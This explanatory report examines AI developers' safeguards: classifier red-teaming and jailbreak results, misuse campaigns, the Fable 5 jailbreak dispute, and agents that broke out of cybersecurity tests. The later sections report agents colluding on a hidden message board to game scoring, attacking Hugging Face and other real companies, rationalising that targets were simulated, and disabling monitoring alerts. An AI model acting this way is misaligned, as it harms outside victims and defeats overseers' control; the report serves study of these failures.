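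Most of the protection comes from the classifiers. On a sample of attacks from Anthropic's red teaming, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and a model trained to refuse gave them 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

When a new danger appears, the team can write new rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter. This takes far less labour than collecting thousands of real attacks, but someone still has to decide that the danger needs a filter.

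### Ten thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype with the help of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports showed Claude answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

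The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. Refusing so much gave it a large advantage in the test, which counted only successful attacks.

One report seemed to break the prototype completely, but the classifier had worked. A bug in the surrounding software sent the user up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier flagged the answer. A product with an excellent classifier can still let harmful text through if nobody tests the code that connects the classifier to the model.

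Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version against chemical weapons. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computation needed by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

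In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. According to Anthropic's report on the challenge, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. In the first five days nobody got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

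Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally respond to repeated attacks. Both points are fair, but a popular product faces far more than 339 people, and for much longer than a week.

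Testers spent roughly 10,000 hours attacking successive systems, including 1,736 hours later spent on a newer version. That is five to six years of full-time work for one person, and most of it wouldn't appear in Anthropic's headcount. The company paid about $150,000 in rewards for the first two exercises, or around $18 per hour of testing. A company with a small safety team could afford that, but it would also need engineers who could fix what the testers found.

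### Why a partial jailbreak can matter

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked the first group for a single universal jailbreak. He argued that even an attack that worked on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects a would-be bioweapon maker to need detailed help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple model. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step. If a project has ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. (The steps probably aren't independent, and the attacker may already know how to do some of them, so the real chance could be much higher.)

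The argument works less well for other dangers. Someone trying to break into a computer network may need only one answer that reveals a flaw they can exploit. A filter that stops every universal jailbreak could still let that answer through.

### A cheaper filter in 2026

The first system used separate filters for questions and answers, and further testing found attacks that exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. This strengthened the defence but increased the computing power it needs by 50%.

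Anthropic reduced the compute needed by checking traffic in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and checks Claude's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal, the probe can flag exchanges on fairly weak evidence without annoying many users.

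| Version | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with a cheaper first stage | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version and no universal jailbreak. The improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in the same 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about one time in nine. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks in the third version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

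In a summary for a general audience, Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The new rate is about a third lower than that of the older system in the table.

The savings in computing are much clearer. Anthropic says the filter adds about 1% to the computing needed when it protects Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%. Computing is therefore no longer a good reason to cover only a few dangers, but wrongful refusals still are, because each new topic has its own legitimate users whom the filter may block.

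The 2026 paper's author list is rare evidence of who does this work. All 29 authors worked at Anthropic, and about half contributed to infrastructure and monitoring. The list includes senior managers and doesn't show how much time each person spent, but it suggests that putting a safeguard into a product takes at least as many people as inventing it. It also makes the 2025 estimate of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic look low, unless that estimate left out most of the engineers.

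### Why Claude Opus 4's filters covered biological weapons first

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with these classifiers switched on. It did so under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (which it has since revised). The framework required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

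Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company couldn't rule the danger out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests. It had started preparing after the previous model's launch, partly because it expected the first version of the protections to need debugging. Anthropic needed evidence to launch without the extra safeguards, which is close to the opposite of OpenAI's decision a month earlier on the flattering GPT-4o update, when testers needed evidence to stop the launch.

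The framework named four kinds of weapon, but the filters at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic said it was considering adding others. Its experts had advised that most of the danger came from long projects with repeated requests for help, so the company cared most about universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic used other safeguards alongside the filters. Slower, more powerful classifiers searched past conversations for attacks the filters had missed, and outside firms watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions if the filters blocked their legitimate work.

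Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that in tests just before the launch, the filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from earlier red teaming, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing.

The company could also repair the filters quickly. In one experiment, it generated variations on known attacks and retrained a classifier on them, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though putting the new filter into the product could take days. But the retrained filter also blocked more harmless questions in a test of graduate-level biology, 21.5% compared with 17.9% before. The refusal rate for biologists can therefore be much higher than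 the average, which is well below 1%.

In the report, Anthropic is unusually open about the safeguards' limits. It warned that the product's classifiers might be less robust than the ones red teamers had attacked, because they were smaller and tuned to refuse less. Protection was weaker against weapons that the company hadn't focused on, and against attackers who needed only a little help. Anthropic had also decided for itself that "robust" in its framework meant placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and it acknowledged that others might read the requirement more strictly.

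Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or up to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable because making a weapon would take weeks or months of steady advice. That reasoning holds for someone who needs help whenever an experiment goes wrong, but less well for someone who can save up their questions and ask them all on one day.

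### Extortion and espionage

Three months after the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the targets included healthcare, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The company banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It then built a classifier and a new detection method for this kind of activity.

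In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a second campaign, which its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. Afterwards it expanded its detection and improved its classifiers.

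In both cases, part of the problem was that the heavily tested filters screened for help with biological weapons, so they would not flag a stolen database. Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's general monitoring did apply, but the attackers got past them. Anthropic detected and ended both operations, but too late for some victims.

A better filter might not have been enough, because ordinary security work involves many of the same tasks as an attack. Blocking them all would make Claude useless to the people who defend networks, and a single request may look harmless even when it is part of a criminal operation. But Anthropic built a tailored classifier after the first campaign, so the delay seems to have come more from its priorities than from a technical obstacle.

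The company's openness also makes this comparison unfair to it. A developer that monitored less or published less would appear to have less misuse.

### Which dangers got filters after an incident

A year later the pattern had partly changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and weapons development. All of the cyberattacks used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and attributes this to their stronger safeguards.

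That is encouraging, but Fable was on general sale for only about two months of the period, which gave attackers less time to use it and Anthropic less time to catch them. Criminals could also choose a less protected Claude model. In one of the biology cases, a researcher working on bird flu in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its services used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given only limited help, so the classifiers had reduced the harm.

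Claude's safeguards also had gaps for weapons other than biological ones. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

| Danger | What Anthropic knew when it added protection | Added protection |
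|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Test results that it couldn't interpret with confidence | Constitutional Classifiers, at the launch of Opus 4 |
| Data theft and extortion | A campaign against at least 17 organisations | A tailored classifier and new detection method |
| State espionage | A campaign against about 30 organisations | Wider detection and better classifiers |
| Explosives and conventional weapons | Several weapons programmes that had used Claude | New classifiers |

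Anthropic acted on biological weapons before it knew of any attack, but it made these additions to its safeguards against other dangers after finding misuse. Waiting is easier to defend for smaller, reversible harms than for a pandemic, which nobody can undo. But giving biology priority hurt the organisations that criminals and spies attacked in the meantime.

Even the biological filters have some deliberate gaps. Two researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, and the classifiers mostly let them continue because the work could also lead to medicines. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, an application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic doesn't claim that these researchers intended harm. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably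 recognise intent in such work, and that the safest approach is to offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Hiring more engineers to tune the filter wouldn't solve this problem.

### Claude Fable 5's withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company had first offered the less restricted Mythos to a small group of users. Anthropic therefore took cybersecurity seriously before the launch instead of waiting for another campaign.

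On 12 June, days after the release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to block foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration both said that concern about Fable's safeguards was a reason for the order. Anthropic said the government was worried about a reported jailbreak, and the administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could bypass the guardrails. The government hasn't published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so its exact legal grounds are unclear.

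The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. CyberScoop reports that Amazon claimed to have bypassed the limits on Fable's cybersecurity abilities. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* also relays Sacks's complaint that a company known for safety was calling the jailbreak minor.

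Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company describing a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. CIO Dive reports that Anthropic and a group of cybersecurity experts also argued that less powerful models had the same weakness.

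If weaker models could do the same thing, the bypass probably gave attackers little they didn't already have. That is a good argument against withdrawing the model, but it doesn't show that the safeguard worked. Anthropic had limited Fable's cybersecurity abilities, and Amazon apparently got past at least one of those limits. The dispute was partly over whether an attack has to be universal to count, a question Willison had raised the year before. The government's concern was more reasonable for software flaws, where one answer can be enough, than it would have been for a ten-step weapons project.

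Anthropic worked for about two weeks with the government, Amazon and others on a fix. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the result as a single filter against the technique Amazon had reported. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre reviewed the safeguards. In a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations.

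The new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

The speed of the repair suggests that Anthropic had the staff to block this technique before launch. Either its testers hadn't found the technique, in which case more red teaming would have helped, or the company knew of something similar and considered it acceptable, in which case it would have had to change its judgement about which jailbreaks matter.

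### How Claude compares with competitors' models

FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, after Fable 5's return, are the best comparison of Claude with its competitors. Fable 5's safeguards, presumably including the extra filter, held up, while testers got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with little effort.

This fits the idea that a safety-focused company ships better safeguards, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well. OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index was lower than Anthropic's and only slightly above Google DeepMind's, yet its product did much better than Google's. So overall safety grades didn't predict the result very well. The UK AI Security Institute's explanation, that robustness depends mostly on the effort a company puts into its safeguards, fits better. By then Anthropic had worked on classifiers for years, and OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its model before launch.

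The tests measured universal jailbreaks, so they favour the approach Anthropic chose. They could miss a narrow bypass like the one Amazon reported, and they wouldn't detect a campaign where every request looked innocent. They also don't cover how Claude behaves when nobody is attacking it, including the cases where it broke into real companies' systems during other tests.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request connected with research on making a virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced it to a platform serving dozens of scientists, whose developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The workaround is informal evidence that Claude's filter was stricter than that model's. It also shows the limits of one company's safeguards, because the work went on elsewhere, and the operator was back on Claude within days of Anthropic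 banning the accounts.

### The head of safeguards research resigns

Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team, was the first author of the 2025 paper and wrote most of the 2026 one. Sharma resigned in February 2026, the month after the second paper appeared.

In a public letter, Sharma warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. Sharma wrote that it was hard to act on one's values, including at Anthropic, and mentioned constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The letter didn't identify a weak safeguard or a premature launch. Sharma's listed achievements from those years included putting defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into a product. Anthropic thanked Sharma for the research and replied that Sharma hadn't been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

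The reply is relevant because the larger Safeguards group builds and runs most of the defences that users encounter. But it doesn't address the complaint about pressure, and a researcher who had helped put safeguards into a product was well placed to notice such pressure. Without specific examples, outsiders can't tell whether it affected any release.

Four months after Sharma left, Anthropic could still train a new filter and get Fable 5 back online in less than three weeks, so it hadn't lost the ability to repair its safeguards. A shortage of researchers would probably show up later, when attackers find a weakness that retraining the existing classifiers can't fix.

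## Safety tests in which AI agents attacked real companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's products held up best when FAR.AI attacked them in July 2026. That same month, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. The models were running as agents, which use tools and work through long tasks without human help. Testers have an agent attack a practice target to measure what a criminal could do with the model. They switch off the filters that would block this work in a released product, so protecting everyone else depends on isolating the test environment.

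OpenAI's agents got past the isolation in its tests, while a mistake had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. Both companies were doing the testing that safety frameworks call for, but the way they ran the tests caused harm.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI owned and ran the environment where its agents worked, although it used some outside software and a benchmark called ExploitGym that other researchers had built. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass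 without solving their tasks. The attack would not have helped them pass, because OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

The test itself was part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented much of the cheating. But it's hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one, and OpenAI needed difficult tasks to find the limits of its models.

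The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how many chances the company had to stop the tests.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
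| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which had then crashed | Rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, stopped the tests and made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

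By the end of June, two groups of staff had seen the message board. The leaders who handled the July incident still didn't know it existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). More people watching for alerts wouldn't have helped much unless what they saw had reached someone willing to stop the tests.

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI realised this nine days after an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Its investigation began with an alert triggered by a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

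OpenAI already had a monitor that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had mostly used it on employees' coding agents rather than in research and testing. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident. Still, the gap in monitoring seems to have come more from where OpenAI used the monitor than from a lack of technology.

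OpenAI doesn't cite a staff shortage or a deadline as a cause, and it doesn't say how many people were on call on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so pressure to launch is a less obvious explanation than it was for GPT-4o. The company says it is still reviewing the "process and operating practices" that shaped its response. METR couldn't supply the missing information because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

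### Anthropic's open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found. In August the company discovered a fourth, which the first search had missed. Anthropic's September assessment covers all four.

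Irregular, an outside partner, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

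PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic took much longer to notice its incidents. The earliest of the first three happened in April, about three months before the search, and the fourth happened in January, roughly seven months before anyone found it. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents. Nobody had properly verified every route to the internet before the tests began, and nobody monitored the tests live. Both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards, and the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the answer. None of these checks required new research. Each company may have assumed that the other had done them, although Anthropic doesn't say so. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as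 if it alone were responsible, which seems right because it supplied the models without their usual filters.

### 150 engineers in the wrong place

From early April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. The number of engineers moved was nearly four times the 40 technical safety staff in the 2025 estimate. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners.

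Among the cases, this is some of the best evidence on whether having many people work on safety is enough. The engineers reduced access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters. That work may have prevented other incidents, but it couldn't protect a test environment that belonged to another company. Assigning a few people to check partners' environments would probably have done more.

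Anthropic also comes closer than OpenAI to saying that it lacked capacity. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the practice tasks models learn from, faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

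The flaws matter because a model that earns rewards for cheating may learn to do whatever completes a task. Anthropic trained an experimental model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the real incidents, but its September assessment found no single root cause. More reviewers could have cleared the backlog but wouldn't have solved everything, because some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

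Human reviewers can't read all the records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At only five minutes each, reviewing those would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. The quality of supervision therefore depends heavily on the automated monitors and on the staff who build them and act on their warnings.

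### Cases at other organisations

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the test needed clear limits on what the model could do and a way to stop it, rather than better isolation.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Three companies have reported such incidents, so it's hard to blame them all on one company's culture or one careless partner. Meta's admission alone doesn't show who owned the test environment, which checks failed or whether staffing played a part.

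### Why release checks miss internal models

Before a release, a company has to finish its checks and get someone's approval. A model that only employees use may never go through all of this. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face is an extreme case, because only a few OpenAI employees used it and it was never meant for customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover it.

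Models that a company plans to release can also spread internally before outsiders finish testing them, as OpenAI's survey answers for 2025 and 2026 showed. In the 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, one other company, apparently Meta, answered that outside tests finished first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to have left the question blank, so they could have the same weakness that OpenAI disclosed. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving many teams access.

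OpenAI also told the institute that an automated monitor covered all standard internal use of its coding agents. That could be true and still be falsely reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't coding assistants in standard use. In the July 2026 index, OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The index measured how much companies tested and how independent the testing was, but none of its six indicators in that domain covered whether the tests were safe to run.

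At a September briefing with Sam Manning, a fellow researcher at the think tank GovAI, Alan Chan warned that companies often run their most powerful models internally without safeguards or much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but didn't say which ones. He also said that published safety tests may not reflect how companies have used their models.

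Companies have a good reason to turn off some safeguards when they measure what a model can do. But a company can remove the filter that keeps the model from writing an attack and still keep a monitor that stops the agent from attacking anyone outside the test. Customers were using better-protected versions than the companies' own testers were. OpenAI found that the systems it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

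### What the companies disclosed and changed

Both companies published long accounts, though Anthropic seems to have given outside investigators better terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation | METR |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, after an initial plan for two | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
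| Scope | Mostly the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July | All four incidents, with access to records from outside the period in which they happened |
| Confidential information | OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report | Employees may share it with METR |

The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its investigators had already published their findings when Anthropic announced its agreement. OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some of their judgements in drafting and editing.

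Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. This omission matters because Anthropic thinks unclear instructions may have contributed to its own incidents. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack.

Anthropic also had to correct its first account of its incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that their targets were real and by taking reckless steps to finish their tasks. The company says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The first account was less accurate as a result, but waiting until September would have left the victims and other AI companies uninformed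 for longer.

OpenAI's most important change is that staff are now expected to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, responders let a test continue after confirming that agents were misusing an internal service. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may stop a test and who may restart it. The new rule requires people to be available day and night, but the company doesn't say how many it has assigned. OpenAI has also extended the monitor that reads models' reasoning to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models.

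Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has asked its partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, state what is off limits and monitor the agent live. In trials, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's argument that everything was simulated.

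OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had halted any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and it also cited the abilities of its Astra model. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training again. The second escape could mean that the repairs were inadequate, or that better monitoring caught something OpenAI would previously have missed.

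### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

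OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

The incidents at other companies support part of that reply, but they don't explain why OpenAI let its tests continue after the alert on 27 June. California can reasonably argue from OpenAI's own timeline that the company had enough warning to act. The timeline is weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI foresaw an attack on an outside company. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

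*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control or a total number of tests. It could include many minor events that OpenAI stopped within minutes. California accuses the company of refusing to provide the details that would settle this, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal records, they could show how many people supervised the tests and whether anyone asked to stop them.

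## Who can delay or stop a release

In several of these cases, people inside the company noticed the problem before the public did. X's safety staff warned about Grok's image tools, OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about a GPT-4o update, and some OpenAI employees saw agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. None of them stopped the problem they had noticed. Hiring more people to find problems does little to improve a release if nobody who listens to them can delay or stop it. A safety framework should specify who has that authority before a launch is at stake.

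### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, staff write up a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

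If the advisory group wants two more weeks to work on a filter and the leadership wants to launch on Tuesday, the leadership can reject the group's recommendation. The launch then goes ahead unless the board committee hears about the disagreement in time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the committee can reverse the decision or order a different course, and that the leadership may decide without the advisory group taking part.

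In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the group. That would protect the group's advice from commercial pressure, but it would also let the group make the final decision on launches without being accountable for the business. A milder rule would let the leadership overrule the group only in writing, with a copy sent to the board before the launch.

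Fewer people make the decision at Anthropic. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the two kinds of report and decided. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and release decisions and making sure that safety work had enough resources, so the officer had some authority over both staffing and releases. If both people had to approve a release, the officer could also veto it, a formal power that no safety official at OpenAI has.

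Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the policy whether the officer manages the safety work or checks it independently. This could matter in the week before a launch, because an officer who has to deliver the safeguards on time has a reason to judge them good enough.

Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Google may well have a clear internal procedure, but a researcher there who wanted to stop a launch couldn't learn from the framework whom to convince, and outsiders couldn't tell afterwards whether the right people had approved the launch.

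| | OpenAI | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff, in two reports | Staff, in two reports | Staff, through an internal process |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No standing committee; the company asks for feedback from staff and outsiders | No group named |
| Who decides | OpenAI Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
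| Who can overrule | The board's Safety and Security Committee | No dedicated committee; the board receives the reports | Unclear |
| Who is told | The board committee; the public, for major launches; employees, who can ask for summaries | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board; staff and the public, in summary | Government authorities, if Google judges the risk to the public material |

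Anthropic seems to have kept its basic arrangement after the policy change, since the Future of Life Institute still credited the company in July 2026 with a Responsible Scaling Officer, along with outside reviews of its risk reports.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They gave each criterion one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. One researcher initially assessed three of the areas and another assessed governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

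They graded only what the frameworks promise. A commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may consider", and a company got no credit for good practice that it described outside its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 16% |
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
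| Board committee on risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Ability to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

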